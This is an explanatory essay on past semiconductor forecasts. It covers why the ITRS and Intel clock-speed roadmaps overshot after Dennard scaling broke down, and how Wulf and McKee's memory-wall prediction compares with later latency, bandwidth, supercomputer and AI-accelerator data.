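The 2005 chapter projected that processors would exceed their cooling limits by a factor of nearly 4 by 2020, compared with more than 20 in the 2001 edition. Much of this improvement probably came from raising the estimated cooling limit at the end of the roadmap from 50 to 200 watts per square centimetre. The 2005 edition's power table was stricter, limiting a high-performance processor to 198 watts on 3.1 square centimetres, or 64 watts per square centimetre.

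That table and the clock table were hard to reconcile. Between 2005 and 2020, the clock speed was forecast to rise 14-fold while the supply voltage fell from 1.1 volts to 0.7. Together these changes would multiply switching power by 14 × (0.7/1.1)², or nearly 6, if the switched capacitance stayed the same, but the permitted power rose by less than a fifth.

The design group added a power limit to its clock model in 2007. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) cut the forecast for that year to 4.7 GHz, half the previous edition's 9.3, and lowered annual growth from 17% to about 8%. This gave 5.9 GHz for 2010, 7.3 for 2013 and 9.2 for 2016. (The table's heading is in MHz, but the figures are plainly in GHz.) A note to the table explains that clocks had recently been slowing and that designers would have to trade speed for power to stay within 200 watts per chip. Later accounts by the same group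 put the limit at 120 or 130 watts. The starting value was the speed of IBM's POWER6, a server chip that went on sale that year and was a good deal faster than desktop chips.

Even 8% annual clock growth did not fit within constant power unless something else improved. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013) explains that the group assumed designers would cut the share of circuits switching in each cycle by 5% a year, a saving Kahng called "magic". The group could already see that real clocks were flattening, but it kept some growth in the model because a forecast of 0% might have stalled work on better transistors and circuits. From 2007 on, the roadmap's clock forecast was therefore at least partly a target, and the group knew it was probably too high.

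ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) still starts from 4.7 GHz in 2007 and limits growth to 1.25 times per generation, or the same 8% a year if a generation takes three years. But during work on that edition, transistor specialists found that even a slower improvement in transistor speed, 13% a year, would cause too much leakage. Kahng concluded that processor clocks would probably speed up by 4% a year from 2013 on. The group also cut its forecast for growth in the number of cores from 2 times per generation to 1.4 times, partly because of power and partly because software could not use more of them.

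### Forecasts and results

The table compares the forecasts with the clock speed of the fastest standard desktop processor sold up to the target year, including the short bursts of extra speed that modern chips allow on one or two cores.

| Made in | Source | Target year | Forecast (GHz) | Actual (GHz) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Intel, from Yu | 1996 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.3 times too low |
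| 1989 | Intel, from Yu | 2000 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6 times too low |
| 1996 | Yu | 2000 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 times too low |
| 1996 | Yu | 2006 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.05 times too high |
| 1999 | ITRS, from Design & Reuse | 2001 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.05 times too high |
| 2001 | Gelsinger (Intel) | 2010 | 20–30 | 3.9 | 5 to 8 times too high |
| 2001 | ITRS, from Kahng | 2004 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.05 times too high |
| 2001 | ITRS, from Kahng | 2010 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 3 times too high |
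| 2001 | ITRS, from Kahng | 2013 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 3.9 times too high |
| 2001 | ITRS, from Kahng | 2016 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 times too high |
| about 2003 | *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems* | about 2008 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.6 times too high |
| 2005 | ITRS | 2010 | 15.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 times too high |
| 2005 | ITRS | 2013 | 23.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 times too high |
| 2005 | ITRS | 2016 | 39.7 | 5.0 | 7.9 times too high |
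| 2005 | ITRS | 2020 | 73.1 | 5.3 | 14 times too high |
| 2007 | ITRS | 2010 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 times too high |
| 2007 | ITRS | 2013 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 1.5 times too high |
| 2007 | ITRS | 2016 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times too high |
| 2007 | ITRS | 2022 | 14.3 | 5.8 | 2.5 times too high |

The ITRS forecast the speed of the fastest chips of any kind, so comparing its figures with desktop chips slightly exaggerates its errors. IBM's mainframe processor of 2010 ran at 5.2 GHz. The 2007 forecast for 2010 was only 13% above that, but the 2005 forecast was still nearly three times that speed. The 5.0 GHz in the rows for 2013 and 2016 makes the errors look smaller, because it belongs to a single AMD model rated at 220 watts, and most desktop processors of those years peaked at around 4 GHz.

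Clock speeds have risen slowly since then. In 2024 Intel sold a desktop processor that could reach 6.2 GHz, and going into 2026 the newest desktop chips from Intel and AMD peaked at about 5.7 GHz. Server processors with a hundred or more cores usually run at 2 to 4 GHz when all their cores are busy, and IBM's mainframe chips run at 5.5 GHz. The desktop record grew from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to 6.2 GHz in 2024, or about 2.5% a year. A 2004 forecast of no growth would have been too low by a factor of 1.6 after twenty years.

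## Why did the roadmaps miss a limit that engineers had described?

Dennard described the leakage problem in the same 1974 paper that set out his scaling rule. In 1999, two years before the ITRS predicted 11.5 GHz for 2010, Intel engineers published estimates of how much power future chips would need. Some of them then helped with Intel's own forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. The forecasters knew about the limit, so the error must have come from how they used that knowledge.

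### A caveat without a date

In 1974 Dennard and colleagues found that almost every property of a transistor scaled as they wished, except its behaviour below the threshold voltage. Below that voltage, the current falls exponentially as the voltage drops, at the same rate per millivolt however small the transistor is. They considered cooling the chip in proportion to the size of its transistors, but electrons move more easily through cold silicon, which would have upset the rest of the scaling rule. They wrote that engineers would have to "accept the fact" that this behaviour did not scale.

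Their concern was computer memory. Critchlow (1999), Dennard's manager at IBM, recalled in *MOSFET Scaling* that the scaling work began in 1970 as an attempt to build chip storage about 1,000 times cheaper than the main memory of the time. Dynamic memory stores each bit as charge on a small capacitor, and leakage through the transistor beside it drains the charge away. Leakage therefore threatened the stored data, but the heat it produced was negligible.

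The caveat gave no date, and anyone who had calculated one from the scaling rule would have expected the limit about a decade too early. The 5-micrometre transistor that Dennard's group started from had a threshold of about 2 volts. Scaling it down by a factor of ten under the rule gives a 0.5-micrometre transistor with a threshold of 0.2 volts, about the lowest value that Taur later considered workable. Manufacturers reached 0.5 micrometres in the mid-1990s, but leakage became a serious limit only at 90 nm, about a decade later. They had postponed the limit by lowering voltages much more slowly than the rule prescribes. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues thought that chip makers had done this partly to avoid a rapid growth in leakage.

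Davari (1995), writing with Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi at IBM, gave a warning with a much more accurate date in guidelines for the next ten years of scaling. They judged that leakage and tunnelling would cause relatively little trouble until 2004. But they warned that lowering the threshold along with the supply voltage would greatly raise standby power, the power a chip uses while idle, and that designers would have to give up some speed or change their methods. The guidelines ended at transistors with channels shorter than 0.1 micrometres and a 1-volt supply. In the scenario that favoured speed, power density had risen fourfold by that point.

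Fast chips did reach 1 to 1.2 volts at 90 nm, around 2004, and stayed near there. Davari and his co-authors had described the end point quite accurately, but they did not say what would happen after it. An optimistic reader in 1995 could have concluded from the paper that ten good years lay ahead.

### Borkar's calculation

Shekhar Borkar directed Intel's Circuit Research Laboratory. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, collected the growth rates of Intel's past processors and extended all of them together, to see what a future chip would be like. This is a constraint check. In each process generation:

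- clock frequency doubled;
- the capacitance that switches, per unit of chip area, grew by 30% to 35%;
- chip area grew by 25%;
- supply voltage fell by 30%, as Dennard scaling requires.

He started from a 100-watt processor in 1999. He calculated that if the voltage kept falling, the processor of 2010 would draw about 2,000 watts and need about 3,000 amperes of current. If the voltage stopped falling, it could draw about 10,000 watts.

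The calculation uses P = C × V² × f. Total switched capacitance grows by a factor of about 1.32 × 1.25 = 1.65 per generation, so doubling the frequency as well raises power by a factor of about 3.3 if voltage stays constant. Borkar allowed two to three years for a generation, which puts 2010 about four generations away.

| Supply voltage in each generation | Growth in power per generation | Power after four generations |
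|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.3 | about 12,000 W |
| Falls to 0.8 | 2.1 | about 2,000 W |
| Falls to 0.7 | 1.6 | about 700 W |

The printed figure of 2,000 watts fits a voltage that falls to 0.8 times its previous value each generation, although the article gives the factor as 0.7. The current also fits 0.8, because 2,000 watts at 3,000 amperes means about 0.67 volts, and four reductions by that factor would take the 1.7 volts that Intel used at 180 nm to about 0.70 volts. Borkar probably calculated with the more realistic rate and quoted the textbook rate in the text. His conclusion holds in every row of the table, because even 700 watts was far more heat than a desktop computer could remove.

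That sum leaves out leakage, which Borkar estimated separately. He started from a 250 nm transistor with a threshold of 450 millivolts and lowered the threshold by 15% per generation, which raised the leakage per micrometre of transistor width about fivefold each time. The total transistor width on a chip also grows by about 50% per generation, so the leakage current rises 7.5 times. The supply voltage falls to 0.7 times its previous value, so leakage power rises about fivefold. Under ideal scaling, the switching power of a chip of fixed size stays constant, so leakage power that starts at 1% of switching power exceeds it within three generations.

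Borkar correctly concluded that power would become the main limit on performance. His remedy was to stop chips from growing. He wrote that a chip about 15 millimetres on a side would stay near 100 watts and need about 300 amperes, which implies a supply of about a third of a volt. Taur put the minimum at about one volt, and processors never got near a third of a volt. Because the voltage could not fall that far, clock speeds had to stop rising too.

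A constraint check can prove that several trends cannot all continue, but not which one will end. Borkar expected designers to give up growth in chip area while still raising clock speeds and lowering voltages. Instead, voltages stopped falling first, and then clock speeds stopped rising.

### Two Intel talks

Later in 1999, Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, gave a keynote to processor designers, with Borkar as a contributor. The slides, *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*, state openly that Dennard scaling was already failing. Frequency was doubling each generation, when ideal scaling gave an increase of about 1.5 times, and Pollack expected voltage to fall only to 0.8 of its previous value. An unchanged design would then use 0.7 × 0.8² × 2 = 0.9 of its old power, where ideal scaling would halve it. Pollack expected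 power density to rise by 30% to 80% per generation, before leakage. A chart showed that Intel's chips had passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate at 0.5 micrometres, and projected that they would reach that of a nuclear reactor before long.

Pollack then calculated what designers could do if power stayed at 66 watts. The area given to logic would have to shrink by 25% in each generation, so the number of logic transistors could grow by only 50%, compared with more than 200% in the past. He wrote on the next slide, "Business-as-usual won't work." The alternatives included more on-chip memory, which has about a tenth of the power density of logic, and several processors on one chip. Pollack still assumed that clock speed would increase 1.5 times per generation. Starting from the 600 MHz Pentium III of 1999, with a generation every two years, that gives about 6 GHz in 2010. This was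 too high by a factor of about 1.5, whereas the ITRS forecasts for 2010 made in 2001 and 2005 were too high by a factor of three to four.

In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, made both arguments in front of some 3,000 chip engineers. In the paper, Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, extended the old trends to 2008 and called the resulting power "prohibitively large" for any practical use. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* reported Gelsinger as saying that nobody knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip. The paper's remedies closely follow Pollack's:

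- special circuits for jobs such as graphics;
- two or more processors on one chip;
- multithreading, in which one processor works on a second program while the first waits for memory, for about 10% more logic and over 30% more work done;
- larger on-chip memories.

The summary nevertheless forecasts 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. From 1.5 GHz at the time of the talk, clock speed would have to double about every two years to reach 30 GHz, or every 2.4 years to reach 20 GHz. Gelsinger had just used almost the same clock trend in the power calculation and found it impossible.

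The two claims are compatible only if voltage kept falling and power density rose sharply. Suppose that Intel shrank a Pentium 4 for nine years, with a new generation every two years. Its capacitance would fall to about a fifth. If the voltage fell by 20% each generation, the same circuit at 20 to 30 GHz would draw between a third and a half of its original power. Intel could then fill the rest of the chip with memory and perhaps one or two more processors, so a 100-watt chip at 20 GHz is not absurd on paper. But the shrunken circuit would occupy a twenty-fifth of its original area, so its power density would be about nine to thirteen times as high. If the voltage stopped falling, that circuit alone would draw about three to four times as much power as before.

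The length of the clock cycle was a second problem, separate from heat. Intel's 2 GHz processor at 130 nm had a cycle of 12 FO4 delays. Four more generations of faster transistors would have brought that design to about 8 GHz by 2010, so reaching 20 to 30 GHz would also have required shortening the cycle to three to five FO4 delays. The 2001 ITRS put the minimum for a clean clock pulse at six to eight.

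Gelsinger could argue about power and still publish the clock forecast because the argument mostly concerned what to do with new transistors. Pollack had observed that a new processor design takes two to three times the area of the old one and runs ordinary programs only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Gelsinger concluded from this that designers should stop building ever larger single processors. None of the proposed remedies involved a slower clock, and nobody had to recalculate the clock forecast to adopt them.

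The 2001 forecast was also too high partly because Intel was correcting for an earlier one that was too low. Gelsinger had helped write Intel's 1989 prediction of 250 MHz for 2000, which turned out to be a sixth of the actual speed. In the 2001 paper, he wrote that the company had "clearly underestimated" the gains, and he introduced the new forecast with the phrase "as was the case in 1989". He also noted that clock speeds had levelled off in the mid-1980s and had nearly doubled every two years in the 1990s. Intel had made its first forecast soon after the slow period and its second at the end of the fast one, and each roughly continued the recent pace.

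Intel lowered its expectations only gradually. *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* (LaPedus, 2003) reported that the company was still aiming for 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade and named power consumption as the major issue. Its researchers had built an arithmetic unit that ran at 5 GHz, and at 6 GHz in the lab. They also had "sleep transistors" that cut off the supply to idle circuits and reduced leakage by a factor of 10 to 100. Borkar put the saving in total power at 10% to 20%, but even a 20% saving is less than the power added by one step of clock growth.

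### Alarms that had failed

Many engineers had good reason to distrust warnings about limits. When Dennard presented the scaling work in 1972 and said it needed an insulator 20 nanometres thick, the audience laughed, because many people thought 100 nanometres was near the practical limit. Thirty years later the insulator was 1.2 nanometres thick.

Optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, had a longer record of false alarms. The patterns blur when their features get close to the light's wavelength, and in the 1980s the industry expected this to stop progress at about one micrometre. According to siliconindia's *The triumph of modern lithography*, the official plan was to switch to X-rays, which would have required particle accelerators as light sources. Fabian Pease, a lithography researcher, wrote that several chip makers spent many millions of dollars on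 X-ray and electron-beam systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Both methods could print finer detail, but neither replaced light. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) cited optical lithography's "unexpectedly long old age" to argue against the idea that a technology's limits can be known in advance.

*Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, a book chapter from the French laboratory CEA-LETI, lists limits that engineers had announced over two decades: a barrier at 1 micrometre, then "brick walls" at 100 nm, then a limit at 10 nm. All of these predictions had proved wrong by the time the chapter was written.

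This record is decent evidence that transistors would keep shrinking, as they did, but weaker evidence about clock speed, because the alarms were mostly about whether manufacturers could make smaller features. The clearest case is the 100 nm wall. The 1999 roadmap warned that progress might stop there by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Transistors passed 100 nm on schedule, so people counted the warning as another false alarm. But voltage stopped falling at the next generation, 90 nm, so as a forecast of the power limit, the warning had the right size and almost exactly the right year.

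A closer look at the physics might have distinguished this limit from those that engineers could work around. Engineers can replace an insulator or find a better way to print, but the thermal voltage depends only on temperature. Still, engineers had overcome predicted leakage problems before. Critchlow wrote in 1999 that thresholds did not scale well once voltages went below about 1.5 volts, but that circuit designers could by then use lower thresholds than anyone had considered practical a few years earlier. He expected diminishing returns eventually but thought the date was "not clear".

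Intel's researchers were just as confident three years later. In *Life Is CMOS* (2002), Sery, Borkar and De wrote that the threshold voltage could no longer scale and that leakage was growing about fivefold per generation, then worked through the available fixes. In one example, giving low thresholds to the 34% of transistor width on the slowest paths made a circuit 24% faster. Leakage rose about threefold, compared with tenfold if every transistor had a low threshold. They concluded correctly that CMOS would remain the technology "for the foreseeable future", but they gave no number to show whether it would keep getting faster at the old rate.

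### Targets, and the missing power limit

A roadmap also has to coordinate suppliers. A new process generation needs printing machines, chemicals, test equipment and design software from dozens of companies, all ready in the same year. The ITRS gave those companies a common schedule. Zeitzoff's slides describe the ITRS projections as "based on meeting key Moore's Law targets". A supplier that plans for a slower schedule than the others risks having nothing to sell, so each has a reason to plan for the ambitious one.

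The tables also used colour to show how sure the industry was. According to SpaceNews, white cells marked proven solutions, yellow cells marked promising ones, and red cells marked problems that nobody knew how to solve. The "red brick wall" was the part of the table where the red cells began. A value in a red cell was a target that depended on an invention, so quoting it without its colour makes it look like a prediction.

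The roadmaps' use as targets explains much of their overshoot after 2007, when the ITRS design group deliberately kept some growth in clock speed to avoid discouraging work on transistors. It explains less of the earlier overshoot. Gelsinger's speech about the processor of 2010 was not meant to coordinate suppliers, yet it overshot by more than the roadmap did.

The roadmap included power figures all along, and the mistake was that nobody had to make them agree with the clock row. A 2005 IBM conference tutorial cites the 2001 edition as showing that active power rises by 50% each time frequency doubles. The roadmap limited clocks by total power only in 2007, but that year's text also repeats an earlier reason, that the need for affordable cooling discourages very deep pipelines.

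### Nickel's inquiry

Sebastian Nickel later looked into the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Nickel was puzzled that the roadmap cut its forecasts for clock speed and supply voltage only in 2007, when the industry had known the underlying physics for decades. He wrote to several industry insiders to ask whether the industry had failed to foresee the problem in earlier editions, or had only kept ambitious targets until it had to abandon them.

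Most of those who replied explained the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question of wishful thinking or hard facts, and he declined to choose between them. He wrote that predicting the future is difficult and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He gave Texas Instruments as an example, saying it had quit much too early.

This is one recollection, and it concerns a slightly different bet. People who bet on transistor counts kept winning after 2004, while people who bet on clock speed lost. Still, the reply describes the incentives well. A company that prepares for faster transistors that never arrive wastes part of its research budget, but if it stops preparing and its rivals succeed, it may lose its market. A sensible manager in that position will plan for an outcome with, say, a 30% chance, and publish it as the plan. Nickel made the same point, that the best bet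 depends on the payoffs as well as the odds. MIRI paused the project before Nickel could ask the roadmap's makers for more.

### How to tell wishful thinking from deliberate targets

The errors in past forecasts look more like the result of people extending a trend that then broke than of a habit of exaggeration. Forecasts made before 2000 were mostly too low, and those for distant years were far too high only from 2001 on. If the industry had always published stretch goals, its forecasts should have been too high most of the time.

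Companies' spending is better evidence of what they believed than their published roadmaps. Intel kept working on Tejas until 2004, whereas a company that privately expected clock speeds to stall would have moved its engineers to dual-core chips sooner. This suggests that Intel really believed clock speeds would keep rising, at least until about 2003, though a manager who gave faster clocks a one-in-three chance might have funded the same project. Internal product plans with probabilities attached would show which was the case. So would the budgets for cooling and power supply, since anyone who truly expected a 10 GHz chip had to plan how to cool it.

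For the roadmap, the most suggestive evidence is the modest scenario in the 2000 update, which gave 6 GHz for 2010. Some of the people involved had this lower number available and chose to print a higher one. The higher number would be a deliberate target if they thought the low scenario was likely, and wishful thinking if they thought it was the worst case. The design group's minutes could show which they believed, especially those from the months between Intel's change of course and the 2005 edition.

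## Was the memory wall forecast correctly?

*Hitting the Memory Wall* (Wulf and McKee, 1995) forecast that in less than ten years slow memory would stop programs from getting faster. The paper was right that processor speed would grow faster than memory speed, but for most programs the date was too early. It also based the forecast on latency, the time a processor waits for one piece of data, whereas bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second, and the energy needed to move the data later mattered more.

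### The 1995 calculation

A processor keeps copies of data it has used in a cache, a small, fast memory on or near the chip. If the data it needs is there, it has a hit. If not, it has a miss and must go to main memory, which consists of slower DRAM chips. The average time per access is

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

where p is the share of hits, t_c the time for a hit and t_m the time for a miss. Wulf and McKee chose assumptions that favoured the cache:

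- A hit always takes one processor cycle, however fast processors become.
- The cache never discards anything useful, so a miss happens only when a program touches a location for the first time. They put these misses at 1% of accesses.
- A miss costs four cycles at the start.
- Processors get 80% faster every year and DRAM 7% faster.

The cost of a miss, counted in processor cycles, then grows by a factor of 1.80/1.07 = 1.68 a year.

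| Year | Cycles per miss | Average cycles per access |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 726 | 8.25 |
| 2010 | 9,780 | 98.8 |

"Hitting the Memory Wall" (1995) assumed that one instruction in five uses memory. Once the average memory access takes more than five cycles, the processor finishes the other instructions while it waits, and a faster processor no longer shortens the program's running time. In the paper's projection, the average passes five cycles late in 2003.

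That date depends only weakly on the starting values. If a miss takes 16 cycles at the start instead of four, the wall comes less than three years sooner. With a 99.8% hit rate it comes after 11 to 12 years, and with 90% within five. The growth rates matter much more, and they were simply extrapolated from trends. Wulf and McKee pointed out that earlier predictions that computers would stop getting faster had all failed because later events overturned their unstated assumptions, and added that their own was "probably wrong too".

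### McKee's second look

Eight years later, McKee (2003), in *Perspectives on the Memory Wall*, called the assumptions simplifying and joked about the forecast with a Hebrew proverb that since the destruction of the Temple, prophecy has been left to fools. But the talk also gave evidence that the wall was real for some programs. Processors sat idle 65% of the time in commercial transaction processing and 95% of the time in scientific programs. With instant memory, the transaction processing could have run almost three times as fast and the scientific programs 20 times as fast.

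Much of the waste came from how caches fetch data. Each miss brings in a line of neighbouring bytes, which is efficient if the program needs them. A program that adds up the diagonal of a large matrix uses only one number from each line. McKee and colleagues had designed a memory controller called Impulse that collects the diagonal entries first and sends them packed together. On a matrix of about 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, this made the sum 20 times as fast. McKee did not expect a better kind of memory to replace DRAM, because of economics and the lack of alternatives.

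### Why latency hurt less than forecast

*Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (McCalpin, 2021) gives a latency of 60 nanoseconds for an AMD Opteron server processor from about 2005. That is about 120 cycles at roughly 2 GHz, compared with the forecast of 726. With a 1% miss rate, the average memory access takes 2.2 cycles, well below the threshold for the memory wall.

The forecast looks better if we count the wait in lost instructions. An Opteron could finish three instructions per cycle, so it lost up to 360 per miss. By that measure, it lost about 4.6 instructions per memory access on average, just short of the five at which memory speed determines performance. For a program that waited for every miss, the forecast was only slightly early.

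Most programs did not wait for every miss. The formula fits a processor that handles one miss at a time, and in the mid-1990s processors were just moving from one to four at a time. By Little's law, the number of bytes that must be in transit to use the full bandwidth equals latency times bandwidth. For the Opteron, 60 nanoseconds times 6.4 gigabytes per second gives 384 bytes, or six cache lines of 64 bytes. A processor that always has six requests outstanding receives a line every 10 nanoseconds, even though each one takes 60 to arrive. Processors also began to prefetch, which means predicting which data a program will need and requesting it in advance.

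In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl of TU Wien disputed the assumption of a fixed 1% cache miss rate. A program accesses each memory location for the first time only once, so the number of misses caused by first accesses depends on how much memory it uses and hardly at all on how long it runs. Reading all of the memory once takes a few seconds at most. Longer cache lines also reduce these misses, and lines had grown from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 to 128 on the Pentium 4. Ertl concluded that some programs would hit the memory wall while others would keep getting faster as processors did.

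This refutes the claim that every program must hit the memory wall. It matters less for programs whose data does not fit in the cache. A real cache has to discard some of that data and fetch it again, so these programs can have miss rates of 1% or more for as long as they run.

By 2008, caches had grown from kilobytes to megabytes and usually had several levels, according to HPCwire's *up against the memory wall* (2008). DRAM latency was still roughly 100 times cache latency, but the formula would have given a ratio of about 3,500.

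The power wall also made the forecast too pessimistic, because clock speeds stopped rising and each nanosecond of waiting stopped using up more cycles. But it made memory slower to reach. McCalpin found that latency had been getting worse by about 4% a year, partly because processors search the cache levels one after another to save power. The processor also has to check whether another core holds a newer copy of the data. Both growth rates assumed in 1995 were therefore too high, and the errors partly cancelled out.

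The University of Texas at Austin published McCalpin's notes for an earlier lecture as *SC16 Invited Talk* (2016). In an analysis of 17 scientific benchmark programs on 2006 hardware, memory latency took a significant share of the running time in seven, but it was seldom the dominant share.

### Bandwidth takes over

Overlapping requests hides latency only if memory has enough bandwidth to deliver the data. Bandwidth has been much easier to improve than latency. *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004) compared four technologies over 20 to 25 years and found that bandwidth had improved 120- to 2,200-fold and latency only 4- to 20-fold.

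Bandwidth still grew more slowly than arithmetic. McCalpin estimated that peak flop/s per processor grew 50% to 60% a year, memory bandwidth about 23%, and the bandwidth of connections between machines about 20%. At those rates, the number of operations a processor can do while fetching one number from memory doubles about every three years. Off-chip wiring is a large part of the problem, because every extra pin on a chip package costs money and the speed of each pin rises slowly.

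Multicore processors, the industry's answer to the power wall, increased the demand for memory bandwidth because all the cores on a chip share the same memory connections. In *About Memory Bandwidth*, Shalf (2007) quoted the supercomputing researcher Thomas Sterling asking whether the memory wall would eventually asphyxiate these processors. Shalf accepted the concern but argued that multicore chips had not created a new problem.

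In a later forecast, *Pinned to the walls* (2011), Stanley-Marbell, Cabezas and Luijten studied 130 hardware designs from 30 years and found that the number of pins doubled every six years. They calculated that if this continued, bandwidth might limit a chip to fewer than a thousand threads (instruction streams running at once) in 2020. Mainstream server processors of 2020 ran at most 128 threads, too few to show whether the predicted limit was right. Graphics processors ran thousands of threads, but the fastest no longer reached their main memory through package pins.

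### What happened in supercomputers

Peter Kogge led a 2008 study of how to build an exaflop machine, and in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (2022) he and Dally compared the result with the plans. They found that memory capacity per flop/s in the top machines had fallen more than tenfold since 2008, and memory bandwidth per flop/s more than threefold. Frontier, the first official exaflop machine, is about a thousand times as fast on Linpack as Roadrunner, the first petaflop machine. By these ratios, it holds less than a hundred times as much data. A scientist who ran a climate model on a much finer grid would run out of memory long before reaching the limit of the machine's arithmetic speed.

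A threefold fall over 14 years is small compared with the fall of about 25-fold that McCalpin's figures would imply. The difference is probably because McCalpin's rates describe processors with ordinary memory modules, while the builders of top machines moved to graphics processors with faster and more expensive memory.

HPCG scores show the effect of the memory wall. The benchmark's main step multiplies a sparse matrix, with at most 27 nonzero entries per row, by a vector. For each nonzero entry, the machine reads the 8-byte value and usually a 4-byte column index, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is 6 bytes per operation, not counting reads from the vector. Kogge and Dally put the total at 8 to 10 bytes per operation.

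Linpack needs far less data per operation because it reuses each number many times. It mostly multiplies dense blocks of numbers, and multiplying two 500-by-500 blocks takes 250 million operations on about 6 megabytes of data, or 0.024 bytes per operation.

A machine's bandwidth divided by its peak speed gives the bytes it can supply per operation. HPCG uses 8 to 10 bytes per operation, so dividing the supply by that figure gives the highest share of peak speed HPCG can reach. The HPCG scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), and the bandwidths come from the manufacturers' specifications.

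| Machine | Bytes supplied per operation at peak | Highest HPCG share of peak | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 0.30 | 3.0–3.8% | 3.0% |
| Frontier | 0.067 | 0.7–0.8% | 0.7% |
| El Capitan | 0.086 | 0.9–1.1% | 0.6% |

Bandwidth alone predicts two of the three scores almost exactly. El Capitan scores below its bandwidth limit, so something else, perhaps its network or the tuning of the program, also held it back.

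The best HPCG score has risen slowly as a result. Fugaku led until TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) put El Capitan ahead in June 2025. LineShine was still first in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), but it is only 1.4 times as fast as Fugaku on HPCG.

Moving data also takes a lot of energy, which Kogge and Dally listed among the things the 2008 study got right. They put a 64-bit arithmetic unit at about 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Reading one bit from the stacked memory of the late 2010s took about 4 picojoules, so fetching a 64-bit number took about 250 picojoules. At 9 bytes per operation, running HPCG at an exaflop/s would require moving 9 exabytes per second, and memory alone would draw nearly 290 megawatts. Frontier uses about 20 megawatts to run Linpack at an exaflop/s.

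### Stacked memory and AI accelerators

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM in a different package. The maker stacks 8 to 16 thinned DRAM chips, connects them with vertical wires through the silicon and places the stack millimetres from the processor, usually on a shared slab of silicon. This short connection can have far more wires than one across a circuit board. An ordinary DDR5 memory module has 64 data lines, which together carry 51 gigabytes per second at 6.4 gigabits per second per line. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 lines and carries 819 gigabytes per second at the same speed per line. HBM4, the newest generation, doubles the number of lines.

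The stacks do little for latency because the memory cells are the same. They also hold less than ordinary modules and cost more per gigabyte. The University of Texas at Austin quotes McCalpin as saying that graphics processors had needed two generations of special memory, the second being HBM, just to keep their balance from getting much worse. insideHPC's *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* adds his warning that stacking doesn't change the features of processor design that make high bandwidth inefficient to use. In 2016 a server processor needed about 100 cache lines in transit at once. Getting close to full bandwidth took six cores, which used six to ten times as much energy as the DRAM.

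Large language models have renewed attention to the memory wall because they read so much data as they produce text. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), a model normally has to read all its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each reads 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read the weights at most 48 times a second. At two operations per weight, that uses less than 1% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Companies use more of the chip mainly by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces many tokens.

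Gholami and colleagues reported in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) that the peak speed of server hardware had grown threefold every two years over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth had grown 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold every two years. The totals were about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. They also compared BERT-Base and GPT-2, two language models of nearly the same size that need about the same amount of arithmetic. GPT-2 took much longer to run because it produces text one token at a time and so fetches more data per operation.

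Nvidia's data centre accelerators show a smaller gap. The table uses the company's specifications, with compute in 16-bit arithmetic. The links are the connections between accelerators.

| Accelerator | Announced | Compute (teraflop/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) | Memory bytes per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0072 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.0050 |
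| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 0.0034 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 0.0036 |

Over those seven years, compute grew 18-fold, memory bandwidth 9-fold and link bandwidth 6-fold, or about 2.3-, 1.9- and 1.7-fold every two years. Memory bandwidth relative to compute halved between 2017 and 2022 and then stayed level, because Nvidia put more and faster HBM on the B200. It fell again with Rubin, which Nvidia announced in January 2026 with HBM4. Rubin's planned memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second is 2.75 times the B200's, while its speed for training in 4-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as high. Shorter numbers ease the problem somewhat, since each one also takes fewer bytes to fetch.

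Keeping up has made AI chips dependent on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5. Moving a wafer to HBM therefore reduces the supply of ordinary memory by much more than it increases the supply of HBM. SK hynix reported in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 memory output. In December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, and it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. The market research firm TrendForce forecast in January 2026 that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by more than half in the first quarter, and it raised that forecast a few weeks later.

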